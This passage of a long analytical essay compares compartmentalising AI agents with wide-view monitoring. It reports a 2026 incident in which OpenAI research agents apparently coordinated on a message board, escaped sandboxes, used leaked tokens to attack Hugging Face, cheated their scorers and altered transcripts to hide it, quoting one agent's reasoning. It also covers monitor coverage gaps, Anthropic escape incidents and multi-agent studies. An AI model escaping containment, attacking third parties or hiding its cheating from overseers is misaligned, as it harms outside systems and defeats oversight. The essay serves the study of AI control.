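Each company had half of the evidence, as the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency did in the Ana Montes case. If the companies had compared their evidence on July 17, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they took over the research cluster. It isn't clear that the companies could have done so by then, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the address. Comparing it then would not have protected Hugging Face, since the agents had finished most of what they did there by July 13.

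### Which sessions the monitors covered

The monitor that OpenAI described in March covered almost all of its internal coding traffic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's reasoning monitors covered many of the training runs for its most advanced models. But they did not cover the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face. It isn't clear whether they covered the training runs in which agents first left messages. If they did, either the monitors missed the messages or people did not act on what the monitors flagged.

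OpenAI estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That timing is plausible because the new message board appeared about two and a half days before the first breach, and some agents described plainly what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor could have seen the problem from that session alone.

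There are still reasons to discount the estimate. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors it ran on past sessions better at catching that type of behavior, and an attack is easier to detect after studying it. A fairer test would run the June versions of the monitors on the July transcripts, or the improved versions on a different kind of incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The June 27 alert reached people at the company, and they let the evaluation continue.

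A monitor also depends on the accuracy of what it reads. The agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts to hide their cheating from the scorer. METR found successful alterations, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately read. The two findings may concern different copies of the records, so anyone relying on a monitor would want to know which copy it reads. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

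### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed Artifactory from the part of its research system where the agents had worked. It now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code written by models, with two separate layers of network controls around them so that one failure shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services its agents share.

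OpenAI extended its reasoning monitors to all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

The changes to incident response may matter more. For the most serious alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff let the evaluation keep running in June because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. The intelligence agencies' 2009 discovery rules similarly shifted the burden of justification.

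OpenAI is also writing rules on which events employees must report to other teams and who may stop or restart a run. One of those events is unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs, which the internal team saw in May.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the agents had learned some of their habits in such runs.

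A second escape had tested the new system eight days earlier, on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. But the company's "kill switch failed", according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

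OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds after a person or program decides to intervene, and it is designed to stop the models if the system itself fails. On July 19, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, so a faster way to stop them would have helped only if staff had also decided sooner.

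OpenAI gave a fuller account of its safeguards on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their sandboxes. Monitors track everything its most advanced research models do. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them. OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were escape-proof.

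These changes combine tighter isolation with a monitor that reads much more, but they don't clearly include a monitor that works across sessions. OpenAI has described a monitor for long tasks that follows everything an agent does and can pause it, but only within one session. Control Room connects the jobs so that staff can find and stop them, but this is different from looking for patterns in what the agents write.

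### The sessions that Anthropic left out

Anthropic had a related problem that summer. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the two companies' incidents using public accounts. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In each, a Claude model reached real systems on the internet during an exercise its instructions described as offline, because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment.

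On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, but the review missed it because some sessions had been left out. Anthropic found it only when it went back to those sessions.

Raftari concludes that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. The gap in coverage may not have been trivial. If the review had left out a random 1% of sessions, the chance that at least one of the four incidents fell among them would have been only about 4%. More likely, the review left out a larger share or the omitted sessions were riskier than average, although with only four incidents bad luck remains possible. Sessions are rarely left out at random. They tend to go missing because they ran on an unusual system or because someone stored them in a different place, and nobody may have checked the safeguards on an unusual system.

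OpenAI's missing evaluations and Anthropic's omitted sessions were failures of coverage, so a better monitor would not have fixed either. A company could avoid some of these failures by comparing the sessions its monitor has read with an independent record of the sessions that ran, such as its computing bills. This comparison does not require anyone to read the transcripts.

### How each position explains the case

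Advocates of narrow access can argue that OpenAI never had the isolation it thought it had, so the case is not evidence against isolation. The agents shared a login and a service that did not separate its users. METR found that together they achieved things none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the group. 700 agents could not have joined one attack if they had been unable to communicate.

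This is a strong argument about the scale of the attack, but a weaker one about whether an attack would have happened. On May 13, a single agent that was allowed to use the internet had already used someone else's exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file. Isolation also depends on software that can have flaws. The agents got out again just after OpenAI had repaired Artifactory, and another model escaped in September after the company had tightened its controls. Because agents are unusually good at finding flaws, a company can't safely assume that its compartments have none, and it needs a way to detect when one has failed.

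The case for wide access to information rests on how the staff handled the warning signs. Raftari argues that OpenAI restarted the evaluations before anyone had connected the earlier signs, which recalls the summer of 2001. But nobody has pointed to a rule that stopped the team in May from telling the leaders who handled the crash in July. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to warning signs. The on-call staff in June also apparently knew about the message board and still let the evaluation run, so the July leaders might have done the same had they known.

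Even if poor sharing was the cause, the remedy would be to give the people who investigate incidents wider access. It would not be a reason to let working agents see more of each other's work. The message board let hundreds of agents do that, and most of them used it to cheat or to attack Hugging Face, regardless of what any of them thought about telling a human.

The third position, isolated workers under a monitor with a wide view, fits the case best. OpenAI had intended to isolate the workers and had a monitor that could probably have caught them, but had not connected the two. Its later changes largely follow this design. The case most clearly supports using a monitor that reads every session. It offers weaker support for comparing sessions, because the agents' reasoning was so explicit that, by OpenAI's estimate, its monitors would have been enough. With a cross-session monitor, responders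 could have learned that hundreds of alerts belonged to one incident and that the behavior in July was the same as in May. Showing that such a monitor is necessary would require a case in which no single session reveals the plan.

Another explanation, which has little to do with who could see what, is that OpenAI had tested the models without the instructions and software that guide them in its public products. When OpenAI later added these in experiments with ExploitGym, which it calls preliminary, the agents' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven agents could have done much less than 700, but only one agent was needed to find the 14 tokens and one to share them.

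Most of what the public knows about May and June comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators concentrated on July 7 to July 13 and did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

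California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state alleges more than 80 escapes by experimental agents. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The lawsuit could produce the internal messages from late May, which could show whether the team that saw the message board told the people responsible for security. If it did not, the main failure was in sharing the information. If it did, those people failed to act on it, and wider access to the information would not have helped.

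## What groups of agents miss when information is divided

When an organization misses a problem, it is often hard to tell whether its people lacked the facts or failed to use them. In experiments, researchers can distinguish the two by dividing the facts of a problem among a group's members, giving someone else all the facts, and comparing the answers. They can then let the group talk and see how much of the difference disappears.

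At the June 2001 meeting about the Cole bombing, a CIA analyst volunteered no information and later explained he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions. The experiments show that groups can fail to bring out what their members know even when no rule stops the members from sharing it.

### Hidden profiles

In 1985 the psychologists Gerald Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. They gave some facts about the candidates to every member of a group and other facts to only one or a few members. Most groups did not choose the best candidate. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favor a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by combining what they know separately.

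Suppose three colleagues have to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A has three advantages, and all three colleagues know them. Supplier B has six, but each colleague knows a different two. Each colleague counts three advantages for A and two for B, so they would vote unanimously for A. If they pooled their knowledge, they would count six for B and three for A, and choose B.

Talking may not correct this, even if nobody holds anything back on purpose. Suppose each colleague has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. All three know each fact about A, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Only one colleague knows each fact about B, so it has a 30% chance of coming up. On average the group hears 2.0 points for A and 1.8 for B, so A still sounds slightly better. The colleagues may also take their early agreement as a sign that they are right,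 when they agree only because they all know the same three facts.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Consilience* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, summarizes the main results: groups discussed substantially more common than unique information, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer when the facts were divided. In the meta-analysis, they were about eight times less likely to find it. Groups that shared more of their unique facts made better decisions.

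### The same test on AI agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI models. In one task, four agents choose where people should go in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies; that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers; and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

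Each agent also has one fact of its own. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill and its driveway. Each fact is much less alarming alone, as with the changed bank details and the password reset. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

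Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, agents with divided information were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

People were somewhat better than the agents at sharing information. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts, so discussion closed about half the gap. On the same tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts, so discussion closed less than a third of the gap.

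More discussion did not reliably improve results. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the larger groups had only five tasks each, and those tasks were different.

To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how they communicated on 18 of the tasks:

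| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a "secretary" agent that summarized each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent revealed all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. They failed mainly at exchanging them. The secretary could summarize only what someone had already mentioned, which probably explains why it helped GPT-4.1 so little.

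In the structured exchange, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This worked much better than telling agents to share everything, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 46.7% on the three tasks that people also tried.

Instructing one agent to argue against the others roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An organization that adds such an agent without testing it on its own model could lower its agents' accuracy.

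HiddenBench doesn't show how often real problems take this form. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when the facts were divided and the agents had not yet discussed them. The agents also had very few facts to reveal. An invoice agent may have seen thousands, and sharing them all with every other agent would eliminate the company's compartments. The structured exchange is more practical, but it relies on agents recognizing which one or two facts are relevant.

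### When agents go along with the majority

An agent may also have the right answer and not say so. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in nine models, some newer than those in the original HiddenBench tests. In each round, an agent gave an answer to the group and, in response to a separate query, a private answer. Agents whose private answer had differed from the majority's sometimes gave the majority's answer to the group.

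The paper's mathematical model uses three quantities. The withholding rate *c* is the chance that a disagreeing agent publicly goes along with the majority. The internalization rate *a* is the chance that an agent that goes along also privately adopts the majority's answer. The net correction rate *γ* measures how much more often visible disagreement moves agents to the right answer than away from it.

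If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the size of the small minority with the right answer is multiplied each round by 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*. The term *ca* represents correct agents who give in, and (1 − *c*)*γ* represents corrections that result from open disagreement. The minority grows only if the corrections exceed the losses, so *c* must be below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, for example, the threshold is about 55%. When 30% of dissenters go along with the majority, the correct minority grows by 27% in a round. When 80% do, it shrinks by 28%, and the group settles on the wrong answer.

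The experiments broadly agreed with the model. Discussion helped less as withholding rose above a team's threshold, on the researchers' own hidden-profile task and on adapted versions of HiddenBench and a medical test. The pattern was unclear on a test of multi-step questions. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. When the researchers made agents always follow the majority, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared.

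Forcing agents to always speak up helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave similar answers in public and in private. Models that reason before answering disagreed openly more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily, so discussion still helped them little. Turning off their reasoning increased the benefit of discussion.

Reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion, even though it used that evidence less well. A company therefore can't assume that upgrading its agents will make them better at telling each other what they know.

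Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that the private answers reveal what a model believes, and "withholding" here need not be intentional. Their model of team behavior also underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong start. It tracks only whether answers are right, but real teams often recovered because a member shared a missing clue. This is consistent with HiddenBench, where sharing the facts solved most of the problem.

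### When agents know the data is divided

HiddenBench agents don't know that others have different facts. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation that is easier in that respect. It divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among teams of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent knew the task and could contact the others through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files.

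Of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9%, and Qwen3-Next 8.2%. The researchers also gave all the data to one agent, to separate the effect of dividing the data from the difficulty of the tasks. On the simplest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 96.7% of the time and a pair with divided data 82%. On the hardest, the single agent succeeded 80% of the time and the pair 41%.

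With enough data for a team of 50, a single agent given all of it solved 26.7% of the hardest tasks, and the team solved none. Dividing the data made the results worse, but the single agent also failed most of these tasks. A monitor that reads many long transcripts may have the same difficulty.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but reason poorly about what they have gathered, though their own failure counts are more mixed. The most common failure, in 37% of the runs they classified, was answering before hearing from enough other agents. In one case, an agent contacted 28 of 100 agents and then submitted a wrong total. Agents failed to agree in 30% of runs, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these failures.

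An agent that knows others have relevant data may still stop asking too soon. The scoring also understates how well the teams would detect problems, because a run counted as a success only if every agent submitted the right answer. To catch a theft, a company needs only one agent to recognize it and tell someone who can act.

### How errors spread

One agent's mistake can also spread to the rest of its team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In independent teams, agents worked alone and software joined their answers without comparing them. In centralized teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In decentralized teams, agents had no lead and talked to each other directly. Hybrid teams had a lead and some direct conversation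 between the other agents.

The paper gives each arrangement an error amplification factor, with a single agent set at 1. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized.

The factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents produced. The factor of 17 for independent teams therefore does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. For example, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so they failed 63.0% and 53.4% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. After Kim and colleagues controlled for efficiency and other measures of coordination, the text-based factors did not significantly predict performance.

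The kind of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, where agents could research company filings and news separately, centralized teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. On a crafting game in which each step depended on the last, centralized teams scored 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. Across all tasks and team types, the average change from using a team instead of a single agent was close to zero.

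Independent teams resemble workers in compartments with no monitor, and they did worst on average. But this is only indirect evidence about compartments, because the researchers divided the work but gave every agent the same tools, so each could have looked up what the others found. They also gave each team roughly the same total budget as a single agent, so each member had fewer steps to find and fix its own mistakes.

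In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 kinds, grouped under poor task specification, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking. One of the 14 is withholding information. In their example, a helper agent had the username format that a login required but didn't send it to the lead agent, which didn't request it, and the login kept failing.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways teams of agents can fail. For example, agents may make mistaken assumptions about what other agents know, and agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs.

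### Cognition and Anthropic

In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents", an essay by its co-founder Walden Yan. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary for developers, one of Yan's two principles was that agents should share full records of their work, not just individual messages. An agent that receives only a summary doesn't know what the other agents have already decided and may misunderstand its task.

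Yan's example was a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple video game. One helper makes a background that looks like Super Mario, and another makes a bird that doesn't match it or move properly. Each has done something reasonable with its instructions, but the pieces don't fit together. Yan preferred a single agent that keeps the whole job in one context.

The same month, Anthropic reported gains from separate contexts. In its research system, a lead agent sent several helpers to search for information in parallel. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, a discussion among developers, quotes its main finding that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal test. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's reasoning at the time, which was that search is a form of compression. Each helper can read a lot of material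 and pass on only what matters.

Some of the gain may have come from processing more text. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* explains that the improvement was strongly linked to how much text the system processed, and that such systems use about 15 times as much as an ordinary chat. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since their teams did much better than single agents on financial research with a similar budget.

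The companies also had different kinds of work in mind. Two agents can search different archives without consulting each other, but two agents programming the same feature have to make compatible choices. Anthropic acknowledged that its approach was less suited to work with closely connected parts, such as programming.

They have since come closer to agreement. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, recommends starting with one agent. It describes teams that spent months building elaborate systems, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. It recommends separate contexts when irrelevant material would crowd out what an agent needs, when tasks can run in parallel, or when agents need different tools or expertise.

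The guide also advises against giving the planning, writing and testing of one feature to different agents, because each handoff loses information. It compares this to the game of telephone, as does jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan. Anthropic makes an exception for an agent that only tests the finished work, since it needs little of the background. This exception is consistent with the case for separate reviewers, although the guide warns that such agents often run one or two tests and declare success.

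Cognition moved in the other direction. In April 2026 it wrote on X, in a post that traeai reproduced, that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. According to ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, one agent still writes the code while others contribute to its thinking. A separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. That figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Cognition also has teams of agents that work on projects for a week, but still finds it hard to train models to communicate and delegate well.

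Although neither company was arguing about security, their experience helps to estimate how much an organization would lose by isolating its agents for security. The loss will probably be small when the agents are searching separate archives, and much larger when they are building parts of the same program.

### From solving problems to spotting misconduct

Li and colleagues compare their tasks to investigating computer failures and analyzing intelligence, where people also have different pieces of the evidence. But few of these experiments measure whether agents can spot misconduct, and there are reasons to expect this task to be harder.

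The agents in these tests know they have a question to answer, but in the company with ten agents, nobody has asked whether someone is stealing from it. The invoice agent can't pick out the facts relevant to a theft if it has no reason to suspect one, so even the structured exchange might never begin. A company could schedule regular exchanges about anything unusual, but the tests don't show whether agents would mention the relevant facts.

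The tests also don't measure false alarms, because every HiddenBench task has a hidden answer to find. Suppose a team recognizes 80% of real thefts but sees a theft in 5% of harmless cases, and one case in a thousand is a real theft. It would raise about 62 false alarms for every theft it caught. Telling agents to look for reasons why the obvious explanation is wrong might improve their score on HiddenBench but cause so many false alarms that they would be useless as detectors. A better test would give agents ordinary work with many harmless oddities, add a connected set of warning signs to a few runs, and count both thefts caught and false alarms.

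The most important difference may be that the agents in these tests have no reason to mislead one another. Reid and colleagues deliberately focused on unreliable agents, not deceptive ones. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers agents that have their own goals. These agents learn things that are hard for their overseers to observe, and may choose whether to share them. One case study is scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals.

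HiddenBench's most effective remedy was to have every agent reveal everything at the start. The software did this automatically, but a company that asked its agents to do the same would be relying on their honesty. An agent hiding a theft could leave out the one fact that gave it away, and the others would have no way of knowing that anything was missing. A monitor that reads the original transcripts could still find that fact, because it doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

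## Whether the limit is access or attention

Agents in HiddenBench usually found the right answer once they had all the facts, but they had only a handful to consider. An intelligence analyst may have thousands of reports to read, and a monitor may have a million sessions. If nobody would recognize the signs of a problem among so much material, removing compartments will expose more secrets without catching many more problems.

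### Pearl Harbor

In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7 still came as a surprise. Historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) argued that the government had true signals of the attack but lost some of them among signals that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. She called these other signals noise. Some of the noise was accurate, since Japan did advance southward, attacking Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor.

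On September 24, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships were in each. In hindsight this looks like preparation for an air raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, and some officers in Washington thought the five areas were meant to keep the consulate's reports short.

On the morning of the attack, a Navy destroyer fired on a submarine near the harbor entrance. Less than half an hour later, Army radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer they called knew that American bombers were probably due from California and told them not to worry. The two signs were split between the Navy and the Army, but the Army officer also had an innocent explanation for the one reported to him.

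Secrecy made the signals harder to use. Only about a dozen officials in Washington regularly saw the decoded messages, known as Magic. Couriers brought the messages in locked pouches, waited while the officials read them, and took them away again, so the officials had to compare each message with earlier ones from memory. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, never received the September message and later said that it would have changed his preparations, though he had an obvious interest in saying this because he had lost his command because of the attack. Wohlstetter counts signals "silenced by security requirements" among the causes of the surprise, alongside noise and ordinary bureaucratic delay.

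The restrictions had a good reason. Japan would have changed its cipher if it had learned that the United States could read it, and the codebreakers went on to collect valuable intelligence from the same source throughout the war. Kimmel's case supports giving one more commander access. But the officials in Washington who had access didn't foresee the attack either.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials were preoccupied with a few familiar dangers. In *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, an article written for the CIA, Northridge put most of the blame on a faulty stereotype of the Japanese. If either is right, more readers would have helped only if some had expected something different.

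### Cables that more than fifty people read

The CIA Inspector General found that between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six CIA cables about the travel of two of the September 11 hijackers. The readers included analysts, operations officers, managers and junior employees, as well as officers on loan from the FBI and the National Security Agency. Some had several chances to look at the information again over the next 18 months.

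Field offices and headquarters units were both required to nominate suspected terrorists for the State Department's watchlist. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had reminded field offices of this in December 1999, less than a month before the first cables, but the two men were not added until late August 2001. The Inspector General blamed excessive workloads, unclear responsibilities and a badly managed watchlisting program.

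On January 5, 2000, an officer sent a cable telling several CIA offices that the FBI had received the travel information. The cable may have discouraged people from acting, because anyone who read it had reason to think nothing more needed to be done. The Inspector General could neither confirm nor rule out that the FBI had received the information, and found no sign that anyone in the Counterterrorist Center had checked.

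If each of 55 readers had a 2% chance of acting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁵, or about 67%. Each reader's chance may have been much lower than 2%. The readers also probably weren't independent, because they had the same heavy workload and the same reason to think that someone else had dealt with the problem. Another fifty readers in the same position might have made little difference.

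Access could still have mattered. The FBI agents in New York investigating the bombing of the USS Cole had the best reason to care about the two men, but they had not seen the cables. One of those agents might have been more useful than all 55 people who had read them.

Attention can also fail when there is little information to review. The CIA Inspector General describes a small number of credible reports from 2000 and 2001 about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. They included an allegation that he was sending terrorists to the United States on bin Laden's behalf. But the Counterterrorist Center had given the main responsibility for him to the branch that captured suspects, and did not make good use of its analysts or its bin Laden unit. It focused on catching him and missed what the reports implied about his plans.

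### The Christmas 2009 bomb attempt

By 2009, agencies were sharing far more information. A 2004 law had created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to bring together everything the government knew about terrorism. On December 25, 2009, a Nigerian man named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His device caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him.

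Five weeks earlier, Abdulmutallab's father had told American officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Other reports partly identified Abdulmutallab and linked him to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, and still others described the branch's wish to attack the United States. In its summary of a review of the case, the White House (2010) concluded that analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC had access to all of this information, but that nobody put it together. It judged that the pre-2001 barriers to sharing information had "largely been overcome."

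The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen failures. A CIA office searched for Abdulmutallab's name, but so narrowly that it missed the key reports. The NCTC's watchlisting office processed the information it received without looking for more. Analysts were focused on threats to Americans in Yemen, and officials told the committee that the relevant reports were among thousands of others. The White House adds that someone misspelled Abdulmutallab's name, which led the State Department to believe he had no valid visa.

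The two agencies' work overlapped on purpose so that one might catch what the other missed, but neither took responsibility for following the threat to its end. The NCTC told the Senate committee that no single organization was solely responsible for connecting the dots. This resembles the case of the 55 readers, except that here the people who failed to act included those whose main job was to connect reports.

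Three of the fourteen failures did involve access. The CIA did not send some reports to all of its own offices that needed them, and it held back one key report until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because her computer account was misconfigured. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought she might otherwise have identified the threat. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, who had taken part in Congress's inquiry into the September 11 attacks, rejected the Director of National Intelligence's claim that this failure differed in kind from the one in 2001.

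The White House had found that information sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure. It mainly examined whether the analysts responsible for connecting the reports could open them, while the committee also considered people elsewhere who might have made the connection. The committee investigated for several months, whereas the White House published preliminary findings within two weeks. John Brennan, who had been the NCTC's first interim director, led the White House review. Both reviews found that people with access to the key reports failed to connect them.

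### Necessary but not sufficient

Advocates of wide access can reply that access was necessary, even if not sufficient. Better search software might have helped analysts catch Abdulmutallab, because they had access to the reports. It could not have helped the agents on the Cole case, who had no access to the CIA's cables.

A calculation supports this reply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has all the signs of a problem, and a 10% chance that this person recognizes them. The chance of detection is then 1%. If the organization widens access so that someone always has all the signs, the chance rises to 10%. Doubling the chance of recognition would then add 10 percentage points, but without wider access it would add only 1. So better analysis is worth much more to an organization that has already widened access.

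But wider access also gives people more to read. If someone with ten times as much material is only a tenth as likely to recognize the signs, the chance of detection falls back to 1%, and the organization has exposed more of its secrets without improving detection. The reply therefore works only if the ability to search and analyze grows along with access. The Senate committee recommended both wider access to some counterterrorism information and software that could find connections between related reports. A panel appointed by the Director of National Intelligence disagreed with one of the proposals to widen access, but the committee stood by that proposal.

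### When most alarms are false

Someone also has to review what a monitor flags. Suppose a company runs a million sessions, ten of which contain real problems, and its monitor catches 90% of the problems but also flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It will flag nine of the ten problem sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions will contain a real problem.

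If a person takes 15 minutes to check each alarm, the thousand or so alarms take about 250 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work. The reviewer sees about 111 false alarms for every real one, so they may well start dismissing alarms quickly. The next table shows how the result changes with the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Problems caught | Share of alarms that are real |
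|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

A monitor that caught all ten problems would add only one real alarm, so the company would usually do better to reduce the false ones. It could send each flagged session to a second monitor. If the second monitor passes on 90% of the real problems and only 1% of the false alarms, a person would check about 18 sessions, eight of which would contain real problems. This depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the second is a copy of the first and rejects only half of the false alarms, about 500 will remain.

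### How well AI monitors find what matters

AI monitors can read far more than people can, but they may not notice everything they read. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could find the decisions by a programming agent that its user would want to know about. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each.

In the first part, the researchers deleted several requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor had to find behavior in the code that the documentation no longer mentioned. In the second, they changed five behaviors in a program so that it contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept answers with a similar meaning. The third part used records of real people working with agents. The researchers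 cut off each record just before the user objected, and the monitor had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention and point to the evidence. In one example, an agent cleaning up a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

For the third part, the researchers split the records into three equal groups by length. The median record had about 9,500 tokens (words or parts of words) in the shortest group and 86,000 in the longest. On average, three models pointed to a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest records but only 42% of the longest. Scores also fell with length on the other two parts, though only modestly on the first.

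These figures don't prove that length caused the decline. The long records came from different tasks, which may have been harder, and a longer record also gives a monitor more chances to pick the wrong evidence. A better test would add routine material to short records. Still, the monitors were told that every record contained an important decision, an advantage they would rarely have in practice.

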